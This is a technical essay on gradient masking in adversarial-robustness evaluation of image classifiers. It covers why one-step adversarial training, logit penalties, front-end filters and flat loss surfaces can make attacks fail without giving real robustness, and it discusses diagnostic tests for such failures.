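Adversarial training takes much less compute if it attacks each training image with a single FGSM step instead of PGD. But the network can then lower its training loss without becoming robust, by learning a loss surface on which that one step fails to produce an effective adversarial example.

Suppose that moving one pixel by d changes the logit gap to

0.5 − 30d + 300d²

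At d = 0 the gap is 0.5 and falls as d increases, so FGSM with a budget of 0.1 moves the pixel to d = 0.1. The gap there is also 0.5, so the classifier is still correct. At d = 0.05, however, the gap is −0.25 and the classifier is wrong. Training that uses only d = 0 and d = 0.1 misses this error, but PGD with steps of 0.01 would find it. Saturation does not cause FGSM's failure, because the gradient at d = 0 is large. A logit loss would not help, because its gradient has the same sign and FGSM would take the same step.

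The gradient can also point away from the nearest error, so that PGD too starts in the wrong direction. Athalye and colleagues credit Tramèr and colleagues with showing that networks can learn such gradients.

Papernot and colleagues measured the effect in 2016 by training networks on FGSM examples and then attacking them with FGSM, using either each network's own gradients or those of a substitute. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

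| Training budget | Attack budget | Network's own gradients | Substitute's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

With a training budget of 0.15, an attacker who knew less about the network did much better than one who knew more, which is hard to explain unless the network's own gradients were misleading. With a training budget of 0.3, this advantage almost disappeared or reversed. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against small perturbations only masks gradients, while training against larger ones prevents the transfer attack. The second claim is too strong, because every attack in the table takes a single step, and the networks were trained against single-step attacks. An attack with several steps could have done much better.

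The failure can also appear suddenly during training. Within about one pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high, so someone who monitors training with FGSM alone would not notice. Wong, Rice and Kolter called this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020).

### Logit penalties, label smoothing and private training

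Some training methods mask gradients even though they keep the logits small. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed three penalties. Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of an image and those of its attacked version. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen, unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits directly.

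Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye re-tested adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet later that year and measured 0.6% accuracy in a setting where the original paper had claimed 27.9%. Mosbach and colleagues examined all three penalties in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They concluded that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing only make adversarial examples harder for a gradient attack to find. They thought adversarial logit pairing might give some real robustness, though much less than its inventors had claimed.

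Saturation cannot be the cause, because smaller logits move 1 − p_y further from zero. The smaller scale of the logits cannot be the cause either, because it doesn't affect a sign step. The penalties must have changed the shape of the loss surface, so an attacker would need more steps or more starting points.

The same reasoning applies to label smoothing. With ten classes and the targets described earlier, the smoothed loss is lowest at a logit gap of about 4.5, so training shrinks larger gaps and widens smaller ones. A network could keep the gap almost constant near this value around each training image and let it drop steeply further away. The gap's gradient near the image would then be a poor guide to where the drop lies, so the CW loss would work no better than cross-entropy. This is only a possible mechanism. Ma and colleagues, who name label smoothing as a major cause of misleading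 evaluations, attribute the problem to an imbalance between the gradients of two logits.

Differentially private training may also mask gradients. It limits how much any one example can influence each update of the weights and adds random noise, so the finished model reveals little about individual examples. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) cite work from 2020 and 2021 in which private training made a convolutional network more resistant to PGD, but they note that this happened only on MNIST and only where accuracy was low. This is weak evidence that private training generally masks gradients, although an evaluator of a private model would still be wise not to rely on PGD alone.

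### A front end that hardly changes the image

Boytsov and colleagues produced much stronger masking with ordinary, fully differentiable parts. They froze the weights of a trained classifier and added a small denoising network as a front end, with a skip connection that adds the network's correction to the original image. They trained the front end on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the data, with a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶. The trained front end changed the image very little.

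The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-18 on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255. The randomised ensemble has three models with front ends and picks one at random each time it computes a prediction or a gradient.

| Attack | Plain model | With front end | Randomised ensemble with front ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 5 starts | 0% | 88% | 89% |
| PGD with gradients estimated from outputs | 3% | 5% | 64% |
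| Square Attack | 1% | 1% | 74% |
| PGD with the frozen classifier's gradients | not needed | 0% | 3% |

Adding the front end cut PGD's success rate from 100% to almost zero. Square Attack still broke the single model, so a full run of AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, would have exposed the model's weakness. The ensemble also resisted Square Attack, probably because the attack compares outputs for successive images, and different models may have produced those outputs.

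Boytsov and colleagues got their most extreme result by combining the front ends with adversarial training of the frozen classifiers at a budget of 2/255. At a test budget of 8/255, the randomised ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, down from 94.4% with no attack. AutoAttack's settings for randomised models leave out Square Attack, so they had added it. They then tried an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the model. It generated adversarial examples on the classifiers without their front ends and passed them to the complete ensemble, whose accuracy fell to 18.2%. With 500 images, the 99% confidence intervals are ±2.5 and ±3.6 points, so sampling error explains almost none of the difference. In the 2025 journal version, they say their main goal is to expose weaknesses in AutoAttack.

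They attribute the masking to the front end but do not explain in detail how the front end causes it. They did rule out the obvious numerical causes. No gradient was infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% of the gradient's entries were smaller than 0.01, with or without the front end. The most extreme entries were 10 to 100 times larger with the front end than without it.

Large entries of this kind suggest a possible mechanism, which one pixel can illustrate. Suppose the front end replaces a pixel value x with

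x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x)

The change is never more than 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. But the derivative is 1 + 10 · cos(10,000x), which ranges from −9 to 11. It is negative for about 47% of pixel values, and at those values an attack that follows its sign would move the pixel the wrong way. If the attacker compares the outputs at x − 0.01 and x + 0.01, the ripple changes the difference of 0.02 by at most 0.002, so the estimated slope has the right sign.

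Such a ripple would explain most of the table, because estimated gradients average over it, Square Attack uses no gradient, and the frozen classifier's gradient doesn't contain it. It would also explain why the front end's training ended in masking. The training examples came from a PGD attack, and spoiling that attack's gradients may have been the quickest way to lower the loss, as it can be in one-step adversarial training. Boytsov and colleagues did not test for such ripples, so this explanation remains a guess.

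### A classifier trained by reinforcement learning

Masking still appears in new training methods. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network guessed a class and received a reward of 1 for a correct guess. Half of the time it guessed uniformly at random, and otherwise it sampled from its own probabilities.

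This method changes the weights only after a correct guess, and each correct guess contributes the usual cross-entropy gradient. With ten classes, the chance of a correct guess is 0.05 + 0.5p_y, so on average the method is cross-entropy training with extra noise and up to 11 times as much weight on examples the network already fits as on those it doesn't. Training also ran for 2,000 epochs, compared with 100 for the ordinary network, which may explain part of the difference.

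The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network with six layers. "Adversarial" means that the training also used FGSM examples.

| Attack | Ordinary | Reinforcement | Ordinary, adversarial | Reinforcement, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.00% | 55.77% | 4.96% | 48.63% |
| Automatic PGD, cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% | 24.87% | 36.27% |
| Full AutoAttack | 11.6% | 11.96% | 19.55% | 32.41% |
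| Examples from the ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% | 9.53% | 30.88% |

The third row's figures probably show accuracy after all the AutoAttack components have been run, with Square Attack last, although Zou and colleagues present them as results for Square Attack alone. In their results, accuracy never rises from one component to the next, and two successive components have identical figures for all four models.

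Under PGD, reinforcement learning appears to add 50 points of robustness, but under the other attacks it adds between 0.4 and 2.5. The plain reinforcement-learning model also scores higher than the one with adversarial training under PGD, but much lower under the other three attacks. The rows are not directly comparable with each other. PGD had a Euclidean budget of 7.0, 14 times the RobustBench standard. The AutoAttack runs must have used a different budget, because the ordinary model kept higher accuracy under them than under plain PGD.

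Zou and colleagues call their own result disruption rather than masking, but they agree that the adversarial examples still exist. They attribute the disruption to gradients that are smaller and less stable in direction. During the attack, the gradient's length was about 0.1 for the reinforcement-learning model and 0.6 for the ordinary one. Successive gradients had a cosine similarity of around −0.2 for the reinforcement-learning model, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary one, so the attack on the former kept partly undoing its own steps.

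The smaller gradient length is unlikely to matter much, because their PGD normalises every step. They prove that the loss can rise by at most the step size times the sum of the gradient lengths, plus a curvature term. With 250 steps of size 0.3 and a gradient length of 0.1, the first term alone allows a rise of 7.5. A ten-class model always misclassifies an example when its loss on that example exceeds 2.3, so this bound is too high to rule out a successful attack.

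That leaves the unstable gradient direction, which also occurs when a fixed step is too long and the attack keeps jumping back and forth across a ridge. Automatic PGD, which shortens its steps when it stops making progress, removed nearly all of the advantage with the same cross-entropy loss. The PGD result may therefore be due as much to a badly tuned attack as to masking, but the different budgets make it impossible to be sure.

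The combination with adversarial training looks more substantial. It kept 30.88% accuracy on adversarial examples made using the ordinary network, compared with 9.53% for ordinary adversarial training. Those examples do not depend on the defended model's gradients, so masking cannot explain the difference.

### Whether masking raises the attacker's costs

Zou and colleagues argue that disrupting gradients has practical value even when it adds no real robustness. Many evaluations use PGD by default, and when it fails, an attacker has to put effort into a more sophisticated attack.

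Their own figures suggest that the defender has to do most of the extra computing. On one Nvidia A100 chip, the ordinary six-layer network took about 20 minutes to train and the reinforcement-learning one about 300. An attacker who has the training data can train an ordinary network in 20 minutes, make adversarial examples on it and use them to reduce the defended model's accuracy to 8.29%. Getting around Boytsov and colleagues' front end took even less computing, though someone first had to work out the method, which others can now reuse. Their PGD attack with the frozen classifier's gradients ran for 10 steps from each start, while the standard PGD attack that failed ran for 50.

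Transfer attacks do not require the training data. Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes for digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, starting from 100 images and requesting 800 labels from each service. Amazon's classifier then misclassified 96.19% of the FGSM examples made on its substitute, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. The budget of 0.3 was large, and transfer gets harder as the budget shrinks. Against another of their digit classifiers, 85.22% of examples transferred at a budget of 0.5 but only 22.35% at 0.25. Attacks may therefore be difficult with a small budget and no access to the weights, but masking doesn't cause this difficulty, because an attacker without the weights never had the model's gradients.

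Randomised ensembles offer the best evidence that attacks really become harder. On CIFAR-10, a plain ensemble of three ResNet-18s kept 76% accuracy under Square Attack, about the same as the 74% with front ends, so the protection came from the randomness. On ImageNet, the plain ensemble kept 2% and the one with front ends kept 48%, so there the front ends did hinder an attacker who can only query the model. PGD with the frozen classifiers' gradients still reduced that ensemble's accuracy to 0%, so the protection holds only if the attacker has neither the classifiers nor a good enough substitute for them.

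## Why a flat loss surface is not evidence of robustness

A failed attack at least tests the model. A flat loss surface can persuade people that a model is robust without any attack, through an argument in four steps:

1. The model fits the example well, so the loss at x is low.
2. The input gradient at x is small.
3. The loss therefore stays low throughout the perturbation budget.
4. The budget therefore contains no adversarial example.

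Step 2 usually follows from step 1, because the gradient contains the factor 1 − p_y. Step 4 follows from step 3 if "low" means below log 2, which guarantees a correct answer. But step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. What calculus gives is

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + ‖δ‖ · max ‖∇ₓL‖

where the maximum covers every point between x and x + δ. To reach step 3, someone would have to bound the gradient over the whole budget. The gradient at x is only one of the values in that maximum, and it can be thousands of times smaller than the largest.

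### Rescaling a linear model

Suppose an image lies at Euclidean distance 0.1 from the decision boundary of a two-class linear classifier. If the logit gap at the image is G, then the gap at distance d from the image along the shortest path to the boundary is G(1 − 10d). Multiplying the logits by a constant changes G but does not move the boundary. The table compares three such models. Its last two columns give the loss at distance 0.11, just beyond the boundary, first as extrapolated from the gradient at the image and then as actually computed there.

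| Gap at the image | Loss at the image | Gradient norm at the image | Predicted loss at 0.11 | True loss at 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.7 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0045 | 0.0005 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 4 × 10⁻⁴² | 10.0 |

All three models agree on the label of every image, so they are equally robust. Yet the second looks about 600 times safer than the first if judged by the gradient. The second model's true loss at 0.11 is about 2,400 times what the gradient at the image predicts, because the gradient norm grows from 0.0045 at the image to 50 at the boundary.

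Measuring the curvature at the image as well hardly helps, because saturation flattens the curvature along with the slope. The second derivative of the loss along the path is about 20 for the model with a gap of 1 and 0.45 for the model with a gap of 10. Adding the curvature term raises that model's predicted loss to about 0.003, which is still 400 times too low.

In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) multiplied the last-layer weights of trained image classifiers by factors from 0.25 to 50 without retraining, which rescales the logits (apart from any bias terms). They then followed the loss along the path of a weak 25-step PGD attack. The loss rose steadily from the first step with a factor of 0.5, but in the example they show for a factor of 50, it stayed almost constant and then rose sharply at one point. They call the flat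 stretch a basin and report that the basins are too narrow to prevent the label from changing.

They also conclude that confident predictions are locally more robust, but this depends on their definition of robustness, which is how far an image can move before the loss rises by more than a chosen amount. If that amount is 0.1, the three linear models are "robust" up to distances of 0.033, 0.077 and 0.098. These distances get closer to the decision boundary as the logits grow, but the boundary stays at a distance of 0.1, so an attacker has to move the image just as far to cause a wrong answer.

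### The logit gap divided by its own gradient

The logit gap divided by the norm of its own gradient is a more useful quantity. For the three linear models, it is G/(10G), or 0.1, which is the true distance to the boundary. Rescaling the logits multiplies the top and bottom by the same constant, so the ratio doesn't change.

The norm in the denominator has to match the budget. A Euclidean budget requires the gradient's Euclidean norm, and a maximum-norm budget requires the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The two-pixel classifier has a gap of 0.6 and a gap gradient of (3, −4), so the ratio is 0.6/5 = 0.12 for a Euclidean budget and 0.6/7 ≈ 0.086 for a maximum-norm budget. These ratios agree with the attacks on the classifier, where a budget of 0.1 was enough in the maximum norm but not in the Euclidean norm. With more than two classes, an evaluator has to compute the ratio for every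 wrong class and take the smallest, because the runner-up does not always have the nearest boundary.

For a linear model the ratio is exact. For a neural network it is only an estimate, since the gap's gradient also changes from point to point. Suppose that moving one pixel by d changes the gap to

0.5 − 5d − 300d²

The ratio at d = 0 is 0.5/5 = 0.1, but the gap reaches zero at d = 0.033. The ratio is therefore about three times the actual safe distance, and saturation does not cause this error.

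The estimate becomes a guarantee if the denominator is a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how fast the gap can change anywhere in a region. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* gives the standard definition, which is the largest gradient norm in that region.

It follows, as that 2026 work also states, that the gap changes between any two points in the region by at most the constant times the distance between them.

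Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turn this into a theorem. If L_j is a Lipschitz constant for z_y − z_j, a correctly classified image keeps its label under every perturbation shorter than

min_{j≠y} (z_y − z_j) / L_j

The theorem holds because a gap that falls by at most L_j per unit of distance cannot reach zero within a distance smaller than the starting gap divided by L_j. If L_j is valid only within a radius R of the image, the guarantee extends no further than R. The theorem includes an earlier bound by Hein and Andriushchenko as a special case, and it also covers ReLU networks, which have no gradient at some points.

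The guaranteed distance depends on the region in which the slope is measured. In the one-pixel example, the steepest slope within 0.1 of the image is 65, which guarantees a distance of only 0.0077. Within 0.025 of the image, the steepest slope is 20, and the guarantee rises to 0.025. That is the largest guarantee this method can give for the example, where the true distance is 0.033.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, derive another guarantee from the gap's gradient at the image, b, and a bound on its curvature throughout the region, a:

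distance = (−b + √(b² + 2a · gap)) / a

With b = 5 and a = 600, this gives 0.033, which is exact because the example's curvature is constant. A gradient at a single point can therefore support a guarantee only when combined with a bound that holds everywhere else.

### The CLEVER score

A useful Lipschitz constant is hard to compute for a large network. A constant for the whole input space is usually far too large, and finding the exact one is NP-hard. Weng and colleagues' CLEVER score estimates a local constant by sampling. For a given image and wrong class, it draws 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image, computes the norm of the logit gap's gradient at each point and keeps the largest. After 500 batches, it fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to the 500 maxima. The fitted limit serves as the Lipschitz constant, and the score is the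 logit gap at the image divided by this constant. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software implementation, caps the score at the ball's radius because the constant might not apply outside the ball.

If an attack finds an adversarial example at a distance smaller than the score, the score is wrong for that image. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack found such examples for at most 4% of images on two networks, but for 15% to 25% on a third, Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues describe the differences between the score and the attack's distance on Inception-v3 as fairly small. Some of their results on smaller networks look worse. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.599, while the attack's average perturbation was only 0.262. So the score is not a dependable lower bound, even on networks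 without masking.

Saturation does not make the CLEVER score overstate robustness. Despite the larger logits, defensive distillation raised the average score on MNIST only from 0.721 to 0.865. The attack's average perturbation rose from 1.500 to 1.548, so both measures show a modest effect.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds each pixel up to one of 255 levels before passing the image to an ordinary, vulnerable network. The rounding hardly changes an 8-bit image, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER would therefore sample only zero gradients and rate the network as perfectly robust.

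A staircase has jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant and the theorem does not apply to it. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which do have one, and argued that any finite sample would miss the ramps if they were narrow enough. CLEVER draws 512,000 points for each image and wrong class, and each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the sample would probably hit a ramp unless ramps covered less than about one part in 1.6 billion of each step. A ramp that narrow becomes a jump again in 32-bit arithmetic. He notes that the staircase can go anywhere in the model, and the ramps could be wider in a layer with fewer values.

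His numerical objection is harder to answer. On a digital computer, any function that isn't constant changes in small jumps, so it is not strictly Lipschitz continuous. Sigmoid units can also saturate until their gradients round to zero. CLEVER does not detect when this happens, so a user with a good score cannot tell whether the model is robust or the estimate has failed.

Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER avoids the saturated softmax by using logits, and that it samples many random points, so it probably reaches beyond any small masked region. For staircase functions, they proposed using BPDA to get around the rounding. They tested this on an ImageNet network with one of two defences, reducing the image from 8 to 3 bits per colour or applying JPEG compression. With the runner-up class as the target, the average CLEVER score fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with bit reduction and to 0.115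 with JPEG compression, so neither defence raised the score by masking gradients.

The reply covers a staircase the evaluator knows about, and Weng and colleagues do intend CLEVER for people who know how their network works. But it does not cover failures the evaluator doesn't notice. Using logits avoids softmax saturation, but sigmoid units in earlier layers can still saturate, which is the case Goodfellow described.

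CLEVER also samples almost no points close to the image, a weakness that neither side discusses. In 3,072 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so practically none of the points drawn uniformly from a Euclidean ball of radius 5 fall within 4.9 of the centre. Yet Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average perturbation of only 0.195 on one of Weng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. CLEVER would therefore avoid a small masked region around the image, as Weng and colleagues say, but it would also miss a steep region there, where the nearest adversarial examples are.

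### Loss plots and gradient norms

People often judge a loss surface by plotting it, but a plot covers only one or two directions out of thousands. In the linear model with a gap of 10, the loss halfway to the boundary is only 0.007, so a plot that stops there looks flat. A random direction is even less informative. If the image has 3,072 values, a random step of length 0.1 typically changes the gap by about 0.18, and the loss stays below 0.0001. A step of the same length straight toward the boundary reaches it. Plotting the logit gap instead of the loss would remove the effect of saturation, but the plot would still depend on the direction chosen.

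Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss along the input gradient for several CIFAR-10 networks. The loss rose quickly and stayed high for an undefended network, and rose much less for a robust one. For networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply close to the image and then dropped again, so their loss surfaces were not flat. The three cases look different in these plots, but the plots show the loss only along the gradient direction, which does not exist for a network whose computed gradient is exactly zero.

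Gomes also measured the average norm of the loss gradient. The table shows some of the results, including accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The accuracies seem to come from about 200 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Training method | Gradient norm, training images | Gradient norm, test images | Test accuracy, no attack | Test accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
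| Ordinary, 20 epochs | 0.0001 | 0.2544 | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| FGSM examples, 16/255 | 0.5189 | 0.7424 | 71.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples, 8/255 | 0.0049 | 0.0204 | 66.0% | 27.5% |
| Penalty on the logits' gradients | 0.0234 | 0.0246 | 63.5% | 10.0% |
| Curvature penalty | 0.0080 | 0.0115 | 77.5% | 33.5% |

On training images, the ordinary network's gradients are about 50 times smaller than those of the network trained on PGD examples. Yet AutoAttack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy on these images to 0%, while the PGD-trained network kept 61% accuracy. Treating small gradients as a sign of robustness would therefore rank the less robust network higher.

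On test images, the ordinary network's average gradient is 12 times larger than the other's, so a reader who judged robustness by gradient size would rank the two networks correctly. This is probably because the ordinary network misclassifies nearly a fifth of the test images, and the gradient need not be small on those. If so, the average reflects the network's mistakes more than the loss surface around the images it classifies correctly.

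### Penalties that flatten the surface

Some defences train the network to have a flatter loss surface. Ross and Doshi-Velez's method, for example, adds the squared norm of the loss's input gradient to the training loss. A network can lower this penalty by becoming either robust or saturated. In the linear example, raising the gap from 1 to 10 cuts the squared gradient norm from about 7 to 0.00002 without moving the boundary. Cross-entropy also falls, so the training objective does not discourage saturation.

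If the penalty is on the gradients of the logits instead, a network can't reduce it by enlarging the logits, because that increases the penalty. Shrinking the logits does reduce it, again without moving the boundary, but also raises the cross-entropy on correctly classified examples. Gomes trained networks with such a penalty at three strengths. As the penalty grew, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 4% to 6% and then 10%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 77.5% to 63.5%. The network with the strongest penalty had 13% accuracy under PGD, close to its 10% under AutoAttack, so the small gain looks real.

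The comparison with PGD training shows more clearly that networks with similarly flat loss surfaces at their test images can differ greatly in robustness. The PGD-trained network's test gradients were nearly the same size, at 0.0204 compared with 0.0246, and its accuracy without an attack was similar, but it kept almost three times as much accuracy under AutoAttack.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019) proposed CURE, a curvature penalty that discourages the gradient from changing between an image and a nearby point. This comes closer to supplying the missing premise, because it constrains the loss surface some distance from the image. Gomes measured their network's accuracy at 35.5% under PGD and 33.5% under AutoAttack. The ordinary networks scored 0%, so the penalty very probably produced most of this robustness. But Gomes took the network from the published work and had no identically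 trained network without the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how large the penalty's effect was.

A penalty on curvature at the image alone would be much easier to satisfy, as the linear example shows. Even CURE's comparison of two points would detect no curvature if both lay in a saturated region, so the second point's distance from the image matters.

Qin and colleagues went further with a local-linearity penalty. Let γ be the largest difference, anywhere in the budget, between the true loss and the loss that the gradient at x predicts. By definition,

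L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + |δ · ∇ₓL(x)| + γ

so a small gradient and a small γ together do keep the loss low throughout the budget. For the linear model with a gap of 10 and a budget of 0.11, γ is about 1.31, and the penalty would expose the problem that the gradient hides. But finding γ exactly is as hard as finding the strongest attack. Training has to search for it with a few gradient steps, and a network could learn to defeat that search, as networks trained on FGSM examples learn to defeat FGSM.

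Measurements of linearity can mislead in the same way. Gomes measured the error of a linear approximation to the predicted class's logit at a distance of 8/255. Of 25 networks, the two trained with adversarial interpolation and feature scattering had the smallest errors on training images, 0.014 and 0.019, compared with 0.071 for the PGD-trained network. On those images, they kept 99% and 97.5% accuracy under PGD, but only 60.5% and 64% under AutoAttack. Their linearity also did not carry over to test images, where their errors were 3.0 and 2.0, several times the PGD-trained network's 0.43.

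### Flat minima in weight space

In a linear model, flatness in weight space is related to flatness around the input, because changing the input by δ changes the output wx by wδ, and some change to the weights would change the output by the same amount. Walter and colleagues use this as motivation, but note that it oversimplifies neural networks, where an input change passes through many nonlinear layers before it reaches the last one. Weight-space measures of flatness also often depend on the scale of the weights. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*, a 2025 paper that compares flatness across training algorithms, corrects for scale in its plots for this reason.

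Some of the best evidence that flatness in weight space correlates with robustness comes from *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021). They studied adversarially trained networks, whose loss on attacked training images keeps falling while their loss on attacked test images eventually rises. Using measures of flatness designed to ignore the scale of the weights, they found that the loss surface became less flat during this overfitting, and that more robust variants of adversarial training had flatter minima.

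Their surface is the loss on attacked images, however, so the measurement already includes an attack. It concerns whether robustness on training images carries over to test images, and it is not evidence that an unattacked network is robust. Early stopping also gave both flatter minima and better robustness, so the correlation between them does not show that one caused the other.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, found adversarial examples themselves in very flat regions. They measured relative sharpness, which for one image and the last layer's weights W is

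‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

where h is the layer's input. They ran ten steps of PGD at 8/255 against four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until about the third step and then fell almost to zero, while the loss continued to rise. The images had crossed the decision boundary into a region where the network was confidently wrong.

The formula explains the pattern because, with two classes, its last factor is 2p(1 − p), which is largest at the boundary and nearly zero far from it on either side. The factor has the same value, about 9 × 10⁻⁵, at logit gaps of 10 and −10, so we cannot use it to tell a confident right answer from a confident wrong one. "Flat" here means low curvature, but the later paper also describes the gradients in this valley as nearly vanishing. Saturation cannot explain that if the loss is cross-entropy on the true class, because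 1 − p_y is close to 1 there.

Adversarial training moved the flat regions further from the original inputs. On networks trained with budgets of 6/255 or more, PGD stayed in sharp regions for all 20 steps at 12/255, but reached flat regions with 50 steps at 24/255. The most robust networks therefore had sharper surfaces under the weaker attack, and anyone judging by flatness alone would have chosen the less robust ones.

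Both papers by Walter and colleagues also try to prove that low relative sharpness limits how much the loss can rise near an image. The theorem assumes a known Lipschitz constant for the part of the network before the last layer, which is already much of the missing premise. It also drops the gradient term because it assumes that training has reached a minimum.

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that this last step is invalid, because the gradients of individual examples can cancel at a minimum without being zero. The counterexample has three training examples with the same input, x = 1, two labelled class 1 and one labelled class 0. The best classifier gives class 1 a probability of two thirds, and the three gradients cancel. Moving the input of a class 1 example from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the published bound allows.

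The gradient term that the theorem omits also matters in trained networks. Opazo perturbed the last layer's inputs for 2,048 test images in five CIFAR-10 networks. When the perturbation was 0.1% as long as the layer's input, the omitted term was typically 10.6 times as large as the curvature term that the theorem keeps. Saturation does not make the omitted term negligible, because the factor 1 − p_y shrinks both terms alike. Opazo also notes that adding the same vector to every class's weights changes no prediction but can make relative sharpness arbitrarily large.

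The repaired bound keeps the gradient g at the layer's input and replaces the local curvature with a limit that holds everywhere:

rise in loss ≤ ‖d‖ · ‖g‖ + (D²/8) · ‖d‖²

Here d is the change to the layer's input and D is the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors. The bound is valid, but it covers changes to the image only when combined with a Lipschitz constant for the earlier layers. Because it limits the loss, it also depends on the scale of the logits. For the three linear models, where the layer's input is the image itself, it guarantees correct answers up to distances of 0.097, 0.024 and 0.0024. The guaranteed distance shrinks as the loss surface at the image gets flatter, even though the decision boundary stays 0.1 away.

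## Tests for an attack that failed because of its gradient

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack's gradient was useless. An evaluator can look for signs of a useless gradient in the gradient itself, in the attack's progress, and in how the attack's results compare with those of other attacks. Each test misses some failures caused by a useless gradient, and most also raise false alarms.

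### Zeros, norms and the attack's progress

The quickest test is to count the entries of the input gradient that are exactly zero. If every entry is zero, a sign step cannot change the image. Repeating the count in 64-bit arithmetic shows whether underflow is the cause, because zeros caused by underflow disappear at logit gaps of up to about 744.

Counting zeros misses gradients that are wrong but not zero, which 32-bit rounding can produce when the logit gap is between about 17 and 103. An evaluator should therefore also record the logit gap at the original image. A gap above 17 is a reason to distrust cross-entropy in 32-bit arithmetic, even if the gradient contains no zeros.

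The gradient norm at each step shows whether the attack ever leaves the saturated region. For the scaled two-pixel classifier, the exact norm is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ at the original image and 250 at the decision boundary. An attack can therefore succeed even if the norm is tiny at the first step. If the norm is still tiny at the last step, the attack never came near the boundary, but the boundary may have been out of reach anyway.

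A small gradient norm matters most when the attack's step size depends on it. *Indicators of Attack Failure* re-tested a defence that had kept 77% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD using the raw gradient. Accuracy fell to 1% under 100 normalised steps.

The loss should rise during an attack, but a saturated loss can look flat while the attack is working. When PGD raises the second pixel of the scaled classifier's input, the logit gap falls from 60 to 20, but the loss in 32-bit arithmetic stays at exactly zero. Plotting the logit gap makes this progress visible. If the gap does not fall, the gradient's direction is poor or the steps are too long. If it falls and then settles above zero, the attack may be stuck, or the model may be robust at that image.

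### Finite differences

A finite-difference check compares the computed gradient with the model's actual behaviour. The evaluator picks a direction v and a small distance η, and compares the slope v · ∇ₓL with

[L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / 2η

The finite difference and the computed gradient disagree if the software computes the gradient wrongly, or if the model's output has jumps or ripples that the gradient misrepresents. The step size η must be large enough to reveal ripples. The hypothetical front end that adds 0.001 · sin(10,000x) to each pixel has a slope between −9 and 11. With η = 0.00001 the finite difference agrees with that slope, but with η = 0.01 it stays close to 1.

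A saturated loss passes the finite-difference check because its true slope is tiny. For the scaled two-pixel classifier and the direction (−1, 1), the exact slope is 6 × 10⁻²⁴. With η = 0.001, both losses round to zero, so the finite difference is zero. With η = 0.1, the finite difference is 50, which exposes the problem, but only because (−1, 1) is the direction an attacker needs. In an image with thousands of values, a random direction would almost never reveal it. The check is more useful on the logit gap, where agreement means that an attack using a logit loss has a correct gradient to follow.

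*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) reports checks of this kind for a defence of ImageNet classifiers. The defence passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random, and then to a frozen classifier. Training makes the filters' gradients point in different directions, so that an attack on one does not work on the others.

Guesmi and Shafique measured a median loss-gradient norm of 1.67 on a vision transformer, with 90% of the norms between 0.44 and 5.72. They also compared the slopes computed from the gradient with finite-difference estimates along ten random directions per image. The median disagreement was between 0.005 and 0.008, depending on η, and they concluded that the gradients were informative and not masked.

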